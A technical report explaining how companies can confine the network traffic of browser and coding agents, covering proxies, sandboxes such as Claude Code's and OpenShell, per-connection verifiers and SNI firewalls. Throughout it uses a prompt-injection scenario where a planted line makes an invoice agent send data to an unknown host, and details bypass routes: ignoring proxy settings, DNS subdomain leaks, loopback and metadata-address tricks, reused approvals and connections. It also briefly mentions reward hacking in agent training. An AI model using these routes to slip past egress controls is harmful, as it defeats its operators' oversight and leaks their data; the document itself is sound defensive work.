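In the Kubernetes examples, all the traffic from an agent's pod belongs to the agent. On the clerk's computer, the agent may share a browser with a person. If it does, the main difficulty is attribution, or establishing which of them opened a connection.

Chrome and other browsers built on Chromium give web pages separate processes, but they normally send the network requests from all tabs through a single process, the network service. When the clerk reads the news in one tab and the agent opens the unknown host in another, the kernel receives both requests from the same process under the same account, so it can't match each request to its tab, although the browser can. Two tabs on the same site may even share a connection.

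Starting a second copy of Chrome doesn't necessarily help. If it uses the same profile (the folder that holds cookies, history and settings), Chrome usually passes the new address to the copy already running. With a separate profile, the second copy has its own network process. On Linux, the administrator can put that copy in its own cgroup and filter it there. On Windows, both copies have the same program path and user, so the administrator faces the problem OpenAI had with `python.exe`.

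A separate account solves this on all three systems, and a container or virtual machine works too. Microsoft uses a separate account in MXC's session isolation, which runs the agent in its own Windows session. Windows attributes everything the session does to that account, so the company can tell the agent's actions from the clerk's in its logs. The initial release supports only sessions without an interactive desktop, which may suit a browser running in the background but not one the clerk wants to watch.

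Running the agent's browser under another account is less convenient for the clerk. That browser doesn't have the clerk's cookies or saved sign-ins, so the agent has to sign in to the portal separately. The company can limit what the agent does there by asking the supplier for a second login that can view invoices but not pay them.

An extension that works inside the clerk's own Chrome profile, as OpenAI's does, can't be separated in this way. Any firewall rule strict enough for the agent would also stop the clerk from browsing. Companies that want to rely on the operating system's firewall therefore need an agent that can run in its own browser.

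### Asking the user about each new connection

Whoever writes fixed rules must know the destinations in advance. OpenSnitch, an open-source firewall for Linux, lets the user decide as connections come up. Its background service runs with administrator rights and intercepts new connections, which the kernel holds until the service returns a decision. For each connection, OpenSnitch shows a prompt with the program's path, the user account and the destination, including the host name if OpenSnitch has captured the DNS reply. The user can allow or deny the connection once, for a limited time or permanently.

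In the invoice example, OpenSnitch would show the clerk a prompt when the browser tried to reach the unknown host. An attentive clerk might well refuse. But if the agent shared the clerk's browser, the prompt would show the same program name whether the connection came from the agent or from an open tab, and the clerk would have to work out which it was.

A web page that loads fonts, images and scripts from twenty hosts could also trigger twenty prompts on the first visit. NVIDIA warns that users who face frequent requests may start approving them without looking. Saving answers permanently would mean fewer prompts, but for actions that break the sandbox's rules, NVIDIA considers it inadequate to let one approval cover many later uses. It suggests narrow allowlists to reduce prompts, together with company-wide blocks that local users can't override.

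The user may be away from the computer when a prompt appears, since people often give agents work so that they can do something else. If no answer comes in time, OpenSnitch applies a default action, which the administrator should set to deny. The task may then stop halfway, but the invoice is not sent.

The prompts are more useful for drawing up the allowlist. An administrator can run the invoice task a few times with harmless data, note which hosts the portal and the accounts system need, and save rules for those hosts. OpenSnitch rules can match a user ID, so a final rule can deny all other connections from the agent's account without a prompt. The clerk's own programs can still trigger prompts.

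## The view that a broker outside the sandbox should be the only way out

In the loopback example, the firewall rule only stopped the agent from going around the broker, and the broker applied the company's allowlist. Some engineers would build the whole control around the broker, running the agent in a sandbox with no route to the network and a single open channel to the broker, which decides by host name what to allow.

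Making the broker the only way out avoids some weaknesses of firewall rules. The broker looks up the portal's address itself, so the list doesn't go out of date when the address changes. Mistakes also tend to be safer. If an administrator forgets the IPv6 rule in a packet filter, the agent has an unfiltered connection and nobody may notice. A mistake in setting up the channel to the broker usually leaves the agent with no connection, so its tasks fail and someone investigates.

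### A proxy setting doesn't close the direct route

Most brokers are HTTP proxies. To open an encrypted site, the browser sends the proxy a CONNECT request that gives the host name and port. If the proxy allows the request, it opens a TCP connection to that host and passes data in both directions. The browser then sets up encryption with the site through this tunnel, so a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has little more than the host name and port to filter on.

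Programs often get the proxy's address from environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, but nothing forces them to read these variables, as OpenAI found with its first Codex sandbox. A browser agent might start Chrome with `--no-proxy-server`, or write a script that never reads them.

If programs in the sandbox can still connect directly to the internet, the proxy filters only the traffic of programs that use it. To check that the direct route is closed, an administrator can run `curl --noproxy '*'` inside the sandbox with the address of an outside site. The option makes curl bypass the proxy, so the command should fail even for a site on the allowlist.

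### How Claude Code's sandbox handles a connection

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox that blocks the direct route out. It covers the shell commands the agent runs and any processes they start, but it doesn't confine a browser agent. It is off by default and works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows.

Suppose the sandbox is on and the agent runs a command that downloads a file over HTTPS.

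1. Claude Code starts the command without a direct route. On Linux, Bubblewrap puts it in a separate network namespace with no connection to the user's network. On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox framework, with a profile that by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.

2. Claude Code sets the proxy variables for the command. The proxy runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. On Linux, a relay program called socat carries the command's traffic to it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the link as a Unix socket, a channel between programs on one machine that can appear as a file.

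3. The command asks the proxy for a host, and the proxy compares the name with its lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty. Depending on the settings, an unlisted name leads to a refusal or to a request for approval.

4. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses.

5. The proxy connects to the host and passes the data through. By default, it doesn't decrypt the traffic.

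The fourth step is necessary because the proxy can reach services that the sandboxed command can't. An attacker who controls an allowed domain could point its name at 127.0.0.1, the machine's loopback address. Without the check, the proxy would connect the command to a service on the user's computer. The attacker could also target 169.254.169.254, where many cloud machines can obtain their credentials. Before version 2.1.284 of Claude Code, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to.

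The check has exceptions. It lets an allowed name resolve to a private address on the company's network, which is useful if the accounts system runs there. If a command requests a numerical address instead of a name, the allowlist and the user's permission settings determine whether the request is allowed. Claude Code also skips the check when it forwards traffic to a corporate proxy, because the proxy looks up the name.

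Programs that ignore the proxy variables, including plain `ssh` and most database drivers, can't connect even to allowed hosts. On Linux, they usually report that the network is unreachable, whereas a program that uses the proxy to request a forbidden host may get a 403 response. This difference helps an administrator tell a missing allowlist entry from a program that can't work in the sandbox. As a special case, Claude Code sends Git's SSH connections through the proxy. This works on Linux but fails on macOS, where the tunnel can't authenticate to the proxy.

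UDP traffic, including QUIC, can't leave the sandbox. A browser behind such a proxy would lose little on ordinary pages, since sites that offer QUIC normally also accept TCP, but video calls might fail.

The sandbox also closes the DNS route that the loopback rule left open. A command can't send its own DNS query to the network, and the proxy looks up a name only after checking it against the allowlist. A list of exact names would stop the subdomain lookups in the Trail of Bits attack, but a wildcard entry that covers every subdomain would let them through.

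A network namespace doesn't block every way out of a Linux sandbox. Programs on the same machine can communicate through Unix sockets, and a program on the other end may have full network access. Anthropic warns that a command with access to the socket of Docker, a program that runs containers, effectively has access to the host. Blocking Unix sockets on Linux requires an optional kernel filter that users install separately.

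### Why this doesn't cover a browser

Claude Code's web-fetching tool runs outside the sandbox, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit it. Local MCP servers, add-on programs that give an agent more tools, also run outside the sandbox, so a browser that Claude Code controls through one would connect directly. When Claude operates applications on the screen, it uses the person's real desktop without the sandbox.

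To cover these routes, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its open-source sandbox runtime. Anthropic says this runtime, which the shell sandbox also uses, can confine arbitrary processes, so a company could try it with a browser agent. But Chromium builds its own sandbox from some of the same kernel features and may not start inside another sandbox without changes. Turning off Chromium's sandbox to get the browser running would make it easier for a malicious page to take over the rest of the agent runtime.

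The company could also replace the built-in proxy with its own, for instance to record traffic. Claude Code's domain lists and local-address check would not apply to traffic sent through the new proxy, so the new proxy would have to do all the filtering itself.

### OpenShell also checks the calling program

NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system for running agents in sandboxes, confines the whole agent process. *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor that starts first, applies the restrictions and then launches the agent as a child process with fewer privileges. The agent's network namespace has one virtual link, which leads to a proxy, so even a program that ignores the proxy settings can reach only the proxy.

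The supervisor and proxy run outside the agent's restricted process but in the same container or virtual machine, so an attacker who escaped the process could try to attack the proxy directly. A broker on another machine would add another barrier.

For each connection, the proxy checks the host, the port and the program requesting it. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the proxy identifies the program by reading its path from the kernel and checking which programs started it. If the program is an interpreter such as Python, the proxy also reads the command line to identify the script. On first use, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the program file. If someone replaces the file during the session, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proxy denies the connection.

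According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the destination and the program must match in the same block of the policy. One of its examples lets two Python package installers reach the sites that host Python packages. A block for the supplier's portal could look like this:

```
network_policies:
  supplier_portal:
    name: supplier-portal
    endpoints:
      - host: portal.supplier.example
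        port: 443
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/lib/chromium/chromium
```

The browser could open the portal, but a Python script written by the agent couldn't, even though the portal is inside the trust boundary. This helps if the attacker's instructions depend on a script, but not if the attacker has the agent misuse the browser, because the browser is the approved program. The check also can't tell one tab from another, for the same reason the kernel can't.

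The block above lets any data through once the connection is open. An administrator can add rules on each request's method and path, for example to allow the portal's invoice pages and refuse its message form. To apply these rules, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. By default, OpenShell only logs requests that break the rules, so the administrator must set `enforcement: enforce` to block them.

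OpenShell is stricter than Claude Code about local addresses. Its proxy blocks loopback and link-local addresses (the range that includes 169.254.169.254), and no policy can override this. It allows private addresses on the company's network if the policy lists the exact host name or the address range.

### Cloudflare's outbound Workers

Cloudflare runs customers' containers on its own servers and lets each customer write the broker as a short program, which it calls an outbound Worker. The Worker runs outside the container but on the same machine, and it can log, change or refuse each web request. One example in Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) refuses every request that doesn't use GET. In the invoice task, this rule would stop the agent from submitting the portal's message form. It would probably also block the sign-in form, so the company running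 the agent would need a rule for each form.

The defaults are less strict than the examples suggest. According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, a container has internet access unless the customer sets `enableInternet = false` or supplies an allowlist. The customer's code handles only unencrypted web requests until the customer turns on HTTPS interception, so without it a GET-only rule would miss a form submitted over HTTPS. Traffic on ports other than 80 and 443 never passes through the code, and it can go straight out if internet access is on without an allowlist. Leaving that route open is the same mistake as setting a proxy variable without blocking direct connections.

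With `enableInternet = false`, a container can send only DNS queries and whatever web traffic the customer has allowed. The queries go to Cloudflare's DNS servers. Cloudflare describes this as protection against leaks to arbitrary DNS destinations. The agent can't contact the attacker's name server directly, but an ordinary resolver forwards a query for an unfamiliar subdomain to the server responsible for it, which could be the attacker's. Cloudflare's documentation doesn't mention any limit on the names a container can look up, so a customer should test whether the DNS leak still works.

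Customers can change the rules while the container is running. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* shows a sandbox that can reach two code sites while it installs software and then loses web access. In the invoice task, the broker could similarly allow the portal until the agent had downloaded the invoice, then close it and open the accounts system. A planted instruction could then no longer make the agent carry data from the accounts system back to the portal. But something other than the model, such as a program that checks that the invoice file has arrived, would have to decide when to switch.

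### Beam's network stack for each sandbox

Claude Code and OpenShell both rely on programs that can use a proxy. The *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a broker that works directly on packets. Reflection used it while training its Beam model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The attempts ran in sandboxes across more than 20 server clusters.

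The agents needed the network to install software and use services. Reflection worried that they might harm outside systems by what they did or by the number of requests they sent. It also wanted to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task properly.

Each sandbox has its own component that processes the packets its programs send. The component uses the network code from gVisor, a sandboxing system that does much of the operating system kernel's work in an ordinary program. If the policy allows the traffic, the component creates a new connection to carry it instead of forwarding the agent's own packets. Otherwise, it drops the traffic or returns a normal network error.

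Whether traffic is allowed can depend on its destination, its protocol, earlier DNS lookups and, where necessary, the identity given in TLS. Permitted traffic travels through a CONNECT tunnel to a broker that serves the whole cluster. The tunnel also carries the sandbox's identity, so the broker can log which sandbox made each request. The broker can send requests for software packages to internal copies, so fewer of them reach outside sites.

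Because the component accepts ordinary packets, a program shouldn't need a proxy setting to reach an allowed destination. That would suit a browser agent that runs several tools, some of which might ignore proxy variables. But building and maintaining the component is a lot of work for one clerk's computer. Reflection's account shows that the design is practical at a large scale, but it doesn't report how many forbidden connections the system stopped or whether any got through, so it doesn't measure how well the design resists an attacker.

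### How a broker can keep secrets from the agent

A broker that every request passes through can also hold the agent's passwords and tokens. Cloudflare describes the usual method, giving the agent a token in an environment variable or a file, as the simplest and least secure. A planted instruction may get the agent to leak any token it can read. Short-lived tokens limit the damage, but many services don't support the systems that issue them.

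Credential substitution keeps the real secret outside the sandbox. Claude Code's version is called masking. The user or administrator lists a secret, such as a GitHub access token, and the hosts that may receive it. Commands in the sandbox see only a placeholder, which Anthropic calls a sentinel, that lasts for one session. When a command sends the placeholder to an approved host, the proxy replaces it with the real secret. Any other host receives only the useless placeholder.

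If the user leaves out the list of hosts, the proxy inserts the real token in requests to every host on the general allowlist. The proxy has to decrypt HTTPS to find the placeholder. If the user hasn't turned decryption on, the service receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the token remains secret. Masking applies only to sandboxed commands and only to the secrets the user has listed. By default, those commands can still read most other files on the computer, including files that contain unlisted passwords.

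Some services never receive the secret itself. An Amazon Web Services client, for example, uses its secret key to sign each request. A signature made with a placeholder is wrong, so Claude Code's proxy has to sign the request again with the real key. It can do this for ordinary requests but not for streaming uploads or links signed in advance. A website that transforms a password in the browser before sending it would cause a similar problem.

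Cloudflare's broker can add the token to a request that contains no placeholder, which is simpler but works only if the program will send a request without a token. OpenShell uses placeholders, and an administrator can have it replace them in request bodies too, including submitted forms. It handles the language model's key separately. The agent sends model requests to a fixed internal address, and OpenShell forwards them without giving the agent the key.

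Substitution prevents the theft of a secret but not its misuse. A hijacked agent that can't read the token for the accounts system can still ask the system to change a supplier's bank details, and the broker will add the token to that request too. Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code also guards against misuse when the agent uses Git. The agent has a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks what the agent is trying to do, such as whether it is sending code only to the configured branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token.

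### The invoice task behind a broker

For the invoice task, the company could put the control program, the browser and the agent's other tools in one network namespace whose only link is to the broker. The broker would apply the company's allowlist without the resolver, because it does the lookups itself. The control program should start the browser with the proxy set explicitly, since browsers don't always read the proxy environment variables.

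When the agent follows the planted line and tries to send the invoice to the unknown host, the browser requests that host through the broker. The broker refuses and records the name so the company can investigate. A script that tries to connect directly has no route, whether it uses a name, a numerical address, IPv6 or UDP. It also can't reach the remote-control port of the clerk's own Chrome through loopback. It might request that connection through the broker instead, so the broker should refuse local addresses.

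The model's access key is the easiest secret to protect because the control program sends it in a predictable place in each request, where the broker can insert it. If the accounts system accepts a token, the broker can insert that too.

The portal's password is harder to protect. The agent can type a placeholder into the sign-in form, and a broker that decrypts the request can replace it with the password. But after login, the portal normally sends back a session cookie, which the browser stores. Anyone who has that cookie may be able to use the account until the session ends. An attacker who controls the browser could read the cookie, although the broker would still stop them from sending it directly to the unknown host. To protect the cookie as well, the broker would have to keep it outside the browser and add it to each request to the portal.

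A broker that decides only by host name can't stop the agent from misusing the portal's message form. A rule on the form's URL could, but the broker would have to decrypt the traffic to apply it, and someone would have to maintain the rule.

### How many agents filter their traffic

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues compared four open-source general-purpose agents, each the most popular on GitHub in its category, and found full network filtering only in NVIDIA's NemoClaw. NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw, a feature-rich assistant, in a sandbox and uses OpenShell to control its network access. They found no network filtering in OpenClaw itself or in Nanobot, which has a deliberately small codebase, and partial filtering in IronClaw, which emphasizes security.

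They then attacked each system in its own virtual machine, mostly with the recommended default settings, and monitored it with eBPF programs. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of up to three attempts. In one test, the attacker tried to make the agent fetch an arbitrary web address. The attack worked on OpenClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot, and only NemoClaw stopped it. IronClaw's allowlist of addresses covers only tools that run in a particular sandbox, which may explain why the attack succeeded there.

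Four systems are too few to show how common filtering is among agents, and the study didn't include specialized browser agents. NemoClaw's result also depends on how the user sets it up. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes a baseline that denies every destination not on its list and asks the operator about new ones. But for NemoClaw's "Personal" tier, NVIDIA describes a mandatory rule that accepts any host name on ports 80 and 443 if its addresses fall within permitted ranges. Under that rule, the agent could probably reach the unknown host in the invoice example, even though all traffic still passed through the proxy.

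All four systems failed a different test, in which the attacker tried to make the agent message people it wasn't supposed to contact. On NemoClaw, the researchers ran this test through Telegram, a messaging service the agent needed for its normal work. A broker that checks only the host name can't distinguish a message to the user from a message to a stranger, because both go to Telegram's servers. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend filters that also check which account a message is for.

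## The view that each connection should wait for a separate verifier

Once a broker's allowlist includes the supplier's portal, the broker opens a connection to it whenever a permitted program requests one. The company may have written that list months earlier. The list allows the connection that fetches this month's invoice, but it also allows a script to contact the portal 500 times in one night. Supporters of a separate verifier want a service outside the agent's reach to approve or refuse each connection when the agent attempts it. Each approval would allow one connection and then expire.

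Checking each connection separately only helps if the answer can change. A verifier that looks up each host in a fixed list gives the same answers as a broker with that list, but more slowly. A verifier could also check how many connections the agent has already opened or whether the invoice has already arrived, and it could refer an unusual request to a person. In *Connection Escrow*, Gopalakrishna (2026) points out that when a user approves a new host in Claude Code's sandbox, the approval lasts for the whole session. A clerk who meant to approve one upload would also have approved every later upload to that host during the session.

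### Why an approval should work only once

An approval that outlasts the request it was meant for can be used for something else. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) reports this problem in the author's own prototype, a macOS broker that holds a coding agent's risky requests for a human reviewer. The agent asked to read `cert.txt`, a link to a harmless test certificate, and the reviewer approved. A script then pointed the link at a file of passwords. When the agent presented the approval, the broker accepted it because the request still named `cert.txt`.

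Commey fixed this by tying each approval to the agent, the exact request and the file the link led to. An approval now works only once and expires after ten minutes. Six of his scripted attacks were attempts to misuse approvals, and the final version blocked all six.

Network approvals have the same weakness if they name only a host. A person may approve a connection so the browser can fetch an invoice, and a different program may then use that approval to send data. Connection Escrow ties each approval to a single connection.

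### How Connection Escrow handles a connection

Gopalakrishna designed the system for agents in Kubernetes pods. A small eBPF program in the kernel catches each new connection, and a program called the interceptor holds it on the same machine. The verifier runs in a separate container with its own signing key. Suppose the browser for the invoice task runs in such a pod and tries to open the portal.

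1. The browser asks the kernel for a TCP connection through a system call named `connect()`. The eBPF program, which the operator has attached to the pod's cgroup, runs inside that call.

2. The eBPF program records the address the browser asked for and replaces it with the interceptor's. The browser therefore connects to the interceptor, and no packet goes to the portal. The browser itself needs no changes.

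3. The kernel gives every socket a unique number, called the socket cookie, which the agent can't choose. The interceptor uses it to match the connection it received to the destination on record.

4. The interceptor finds out which process opened the connection and which pod the process belongs to, and it computes a hash of the program file. A child process stays in the pod's cgroup, and a renamed copy of a program has the same hash, so neither trick hides where the connection came from.

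5. The interceptor waits up to 150 milliseconds for the first bytes from the browser and keeps them. In an unencrypted web request, they contain the method, host and path. For an encrypted site such as the portal, they are the TLS greeting, which normally states the host name.

6. The interceptor sends these details to the verifier, using a secret key that the agent's pod doesn't have. The verifier applies its rules for that pod and returns a signed verdict.

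7. If the verdict approves the connection and passes the interceptor's checks, the interceptor connects to the portal, sends the held bytes and then relays data in both directions. Otherwise it resets the browser's connection.

The contents of the verdict make it useless for any other connection:

| Part of the verdict | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Escrow ID | Names the held connection, which the interceptor can release only once |
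| Socket cookie | Ties the verdict to one socket |
| Hash of the destination and first bytes | Ties the verdict to one address and one opening message |
| Allow or deny | States the decision |
| Times of issue and expiry | Limit how long an approval lasts |
| Nonce, a value used only once | Makes each verdict distinct |
| Signature | Lets the interceptor detect a forged or altered verdict |

The interceptor also sets a deadline for the verdict, which was one second in the tests. If the verifier is down or doesn't answer in time, the interceptor resets the connection and retires the escrow ID, so a late approval has no effect. Because the system fails closed, a company that relies on it would need to keep the verifier running for its agents to work at all.

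The verifier's rules can allow a connection, deny it or hold it for an operator. They can match the host name, address, port and, for unencrypted requests, the method and path. The verifier can also limit how many connections a pod may open in a given time, which would stop the script that contacts the portal 500 times in one night. A one-second deadline is too short for a person to respond, so a company that wants the clerk to approve some connections would have to lengthen it. Gopalakrishna recommends holding only the destinations that are hard to judge and deciding the rest automatically.

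If a rule matches host names, the verifier would have to check that the name belongs to the address, because the agent's program supplies both. The interceptor takes the name from the program's greeting and connects to the address the program asked for, so a hijacked program could presumably state the portal's name while connecting to the attacker's address. A broker that looks up the name itself avoids this problem.

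Connection Escrow allows DNS queries to the cluster's own resolver and blocks all other UDP traffic, including QUIC. It holds neither for a verdict. Data can still leak through the permitted resolver, as Gopalakrishna acknowledges, because name lookups happen before `connect()`.

### Other places to hold the connection

Linux offers several other places to intercept a connection, and Gopalakrishna preferred `connect()` to three of them.

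OpenSnitch uses a packet queue, which holds the first packet of a connection before the client has sent the host name in its TLS ClientHello. The program that decides whether to allow the connection also has to work out from the packet which process sent it.

A Linux security module, or an eBPF program attached at the same point, can check a process's request to connect. The kernel knows then which process made the request. But the check has to return a result immediately, so it can't wait for a verifier in another container. It suits rules that the administrator has loaded in advance.

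A plain redirect uses a packet-filter rule to send connections to the interceptor. Gopalakrishna also built this version, for clusters that can't load eBPF programs. The rule selects traffic by user ID, so it depends on the agent having no administrator rights. The interceptor has to search the system's process list to find the sender, which took about 2.0 milliseconds, compared with 0.9 for the eBPF version.

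The `connect()` hook runs while the kernel can still identify the process that is connecting. The hook redirects the connection to the interceptor without having to decide whether to allow it. The connection waits there for the verifier after the browser has sent its opening message.

A tutorial from iximiuz Labs uses the same hook to send a program's traffic to a proxy, and *Grimlock* (2026) describes a similar system that uses eBPF to force agents' traffic through a guard proxy. A company that prefers a broker could therefore use such a hook to catch traffic from programs that ignore their proxy settings.

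Gopalakrishna claims novelty for the combination of five properties: an outside verdict, attribution to a process and workload, a block before any packet leaves, a deadline, and a single-use approval. The Envoy proxy, for example, can already hold a request while an external service decides, but it handles only traffic that passes through it and doesn't identify the process.

### What the tests found

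Gopalakrishna wrote 36 checks. In each one, a test program tried to connect while a test server recorded what it received. The eBPF version passed all 36. The redirect version passed 33, and the other three didn't apply to it because they concern UDP.

Several checks tested whether connections could bypass the hold. The interceptor caught connections from a child process and from a renamed copy of the Python interpreter. When the agent tried to contact the verifier, the system held that connection too and refused it. Other checks tested the approval process. The interceptor rejected verdicts that had the wrong signature, named a different socket or destination, had expired, or had already been used to open a connection. With the verifier switched off, even a permitted destination was unreachable.

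To measure the delay, Gopalakrishna opened 200 connections one after another on a virtual machine with two processors. The median hold was 4.3 milliseconds, and 95% of holds took 6.8 milliseconds or less. The exchange with the verifier took about half of the median time, though evaluating the verifier's rules took only 0.024 milliseconds. With 16 agents running at once, the median hold rose to 31.5 milliseconds.

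In a separate test on a small Kubernetes cluster, six pods opened 100 connections each. The system held and released all 600 at 59 per second, with a median hold of 18 milliseconds. Gopalakrishna attributes the slowdown mainly to the interceptor, a single Python process, and expects a compiled version to be faster, though he hasn't built one.

These results show that the mechanism works and that its basic overhead is small. They are weaker evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker. One independent researcher designed the system, chose the attacks and ran the tests, so the suite covers the attacks he thought of. His code is public, so others can test it against other attacks.

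The prototype also covers only IPv4, so an operator would have to turn IPv6 off in the pod or block it separately. Like other controls in the kernel, the system can be relied on only if the attacker doesn't have administrator rights on the machine.

The test programs, such as a short Python script and the command-line tool curl, were simple clients that each made a few requests, and none was a browser.

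### How long a web page would take

Published figures allow a rough estimate of how many connections a web page opens. The *Page Weight* chapter of the Web Almanac, a yearly survey of the web, reports that the median desktop page made 77 requests in July 2025. For such a page to open 70 connections, nearly every request would need its own. Connection counts are usually much lower. The survey's 2022 *HTTP* chapter found a median of 12 connections, and 32 at the 90th percentile, for mobile pages that used HTTP/2, a version of the web's protocol that sends many requests over one connection.

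The table applies Gopalakrishna's measurements to these counts. The first estimate assumes that the browser opens connections one at a time and each waits 4.3 milliseconds. The second assumes that the browser opens them in a burst and the system handles 59 per second, as in the cluster test.

| Connections on the page | One at a time | In a burst |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
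| 32 | 0.14 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 70 | 0.3 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

Both estimates apply only to a nearby verifier that decides every connection automatically. If each exchange with a distant verifier took an extra 20 milliseconds, 70 connections opened one at a time would take 1.4 seconds longer. The burst figures are probably too high, because the cluster's rate includes time the test programs would have spent on lookups and connections anyway.

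Blocking QUIC could increase the number of held connections. *HTTP protocol mix* (2026), a survey of about 190,000 sites, found that 34.4% of requests used HTTP/3, the version of HTTP that runs over QUIC. With QUIC blocked, the browser would normally send those requests over TCP, and the interceptor would hold the connections.

For most pages, the delay would be small compared with the seconds a model may take to choose its next action. The deadline could cause more trouble than the delay. If a burst of 70 connections took 1.2 seconds and the deadline was one second, the interceptor might reset the last few. The page could then load without some of its images or scripts, and a button might fail for no reason visible to the agent. An operator would need to set a deadline long enough for the busiest pages.

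A connection is much slower if it has to wait for a person. If the clerk had to approve each host on a page with 12 connections, the agent would spend most of its time waiting, and the clerk would face the same stream of prompts as with OpenSnitch.

### The comparison with a proxy

Gopalakrishna also compared Connection Escrow with a proxy on the cluster as ways to keep an agent from posting data to a forbidden service. In the proxy case, an `HTTP_PROXY` variable pointed the agent to a proxy that refused everything. The agent made one request with an ordinary web client, which used the proxy, and another through a raw socket, which ignored the variable.

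| Control | Ordinary web client | Raw socket | Posts the service received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy setting | Blocked | Got through | 1 |
| Connection Escrow | Blocked | Blocked | 0 |

The pod in the proxy case still had a direct route to the service, as in OpenAI's first Codex sandbox. Gopalakrishna didn't test a broker that is the only route out of the pod. Such a broker would also have stopped the raw socket.

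The experiment therefore doesn't show that a verifier stops more attacks than a properly installed broker. A fairer test would close the direct route in both setups and run the same attacks against each. Any difference in results would then come from what the verifier adds, such as single-use approvals and limits on the number of connections.

### One verdict can cover many requests

The verifier decides once per connection, but a browser can send many requests over an approved connection. HTTP/1.1 lets a browser send requests one after another over the same connection, and HTTP/2 lets it send many at once. According to the Web Almanac, only 21% to 22% of home pages still loaded over HTTP/1.1 in 2024. With 72 requests on the median mobile page and about 12 connections, each decision would cover about six requests, although the request and connection counts come from different years.

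That average covers only the first load of a page. If the agent clicks through several pages on the portal, the browser may use the same connection throughout. For *Sharding and HTTP/2 Connection Reuse Revisited* (2021), Sander, Blöcher and colleagues loaded about 80,000 popular websites in Chromium. Only 3.5% of the connections closed before the measurement ended, and half of those had lasted more than two minutes.

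In the invoice task, the verifier approves the browser's connection to the portal based on the TLS greeting. The agent then signs in, reads the page with the planted line, and pastes the invoice into the message form for the attacker's account. All of this can travel over the connection the verifier approved before the agent read the planted line. Gopalakrishna acknowledges that his connection check doesn't cover attacks that reuse a released connection.

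A connection can even carry requests for a different host. Sander and colleagues explain that HTTP/2 allows this if the second host name resolves to the same address and the site's certificate also covers that name. The risk is modest when the names on a certificate all belong to one company, as they often do. But some hosting services use one certificate for all their customers' subdomains. If the portal and the attacker's site were both on such a service, the browser might send a request for the attacker's site over the portal's connection, and the verifier would not receive the second name.

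A broker is less exposed to this problem. A browser that uses an HTTP proxy normally leaves the address lookup to the proxy, so it can't detect that two hosts share an address. It should therefore request a separate tunnel to each host. Within a tunnel, though, a broker that doesn't decrypt traffic has the same difficulty as the verifier.

Browsers also open more connections than they need. Sander and colleagues found at least one redundant connection on 95% of the popular sites they tested that used HTTP/2. The main cause was DNS load balancing, which sends a browser to different addresses for related hosts. Chromium also uses separate connections for requests that carry cookies and requests that don't. The verifier has to rule on each extra connection, but these connections don't correspond to steps that a company would want to approve separately, such as reading an invoice and then sending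 a message.

An operator can make each verdict cover somewhat less traffic. Starting a new browser for each task closes the old connections, so an approval from last month's invoice can't carry over to this month's. The interceptor stays in the path of every released connection, so a modified version could also close each one after a short time and require a new verdict. That would add to the delay and might interrupt an upload. It also wouldn't give the verifier any more information, because each new greeting to the portal would contain the same host name. Gopalakrishna addresses this with a second check, which reads the data the agent's software writes before it is encrypted.

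For the invoice task, single-use approval seems most useful for connections to the accounts system. The company could let the verifier approve connections to the portal automatically and hold the first connection to the accounts system until the clerk confirms that an invoice is ready to enter. The clerk would get one prompt a month. The agent would need another approval if a planted instruction made it start a new browser and return to the accounts system a week later.

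## What a filter can tell from encrypted traffic

The verifier can't read an invoice that the agent sends over a connection the verifier has already approved. How much a filter can read depends on where it is and whether it decrypts the traffic. The table shows what information five kinds of filter can get from an HTTPS request.

| Filter | Address | Host name | Path | Method | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
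| Address rule | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| DNS filter | Only the addresses in DNS replies | The name a program looks up | No | No | No |
| SNI filter | Yes | The name the client states | No | No | No |
| TLS-terminating broker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filter in the browser | Not if a proxy does the lookup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the page and tab as well |

Only a browser filter or a broker that decrypts traffic can distinguish reading an invoice from sending a message. Other filters have to rely on the destination's name or address, and a program can misstate the name or avoid looking it up.

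### AWS's firewall for a hosted agent browser

AgentCore Browser, the hosted browser that accepts Chrome's enterprise policies, can also run in a private network that the customer controls. In April 2026, AWS published a design that filters this browser's traffic by SNI. A request takes the following route:

1. The browser runs in a private subnet, a part of the network whose machines have no public addresses. It sends an HTTPS request.

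2. The network's routing table sends the traffic to a gateway that replaces the browser's private address with its own.

3. The gateway passes the traffic to AWS Network Firewall, which reads the host name in the TLS greeting.

4. If the name is on the allowlist, the firewall forwards the traffic to the internet. Otherwise it drops the traffic.

5. Replies come back through the firewall.

The browser needs no proxy settings because the subnet's only way out is through the firewall. But the firewall has to let the TCP connection open before it can check the host's name, because the browser sends the name afterwards, in its greeting. AWS therefore tells customers to use the default action `aws:drop_established`. The stricter `aws:drop_strict` would block the connection's opening packets, so the firewall would never receive the name. In the invoice example, the unknown host would receive the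 connection attempt but not the invoice.

AWS's sample allowlist includes `.amazonaws.com`, which covers every subdomain. AWS warns that this entry also allows traffic to public storage buckets and web functions. An attacker could rent one of these, so AWS recommends reaching its services through private endpoints and listing only the specific outside domains the agent needs.

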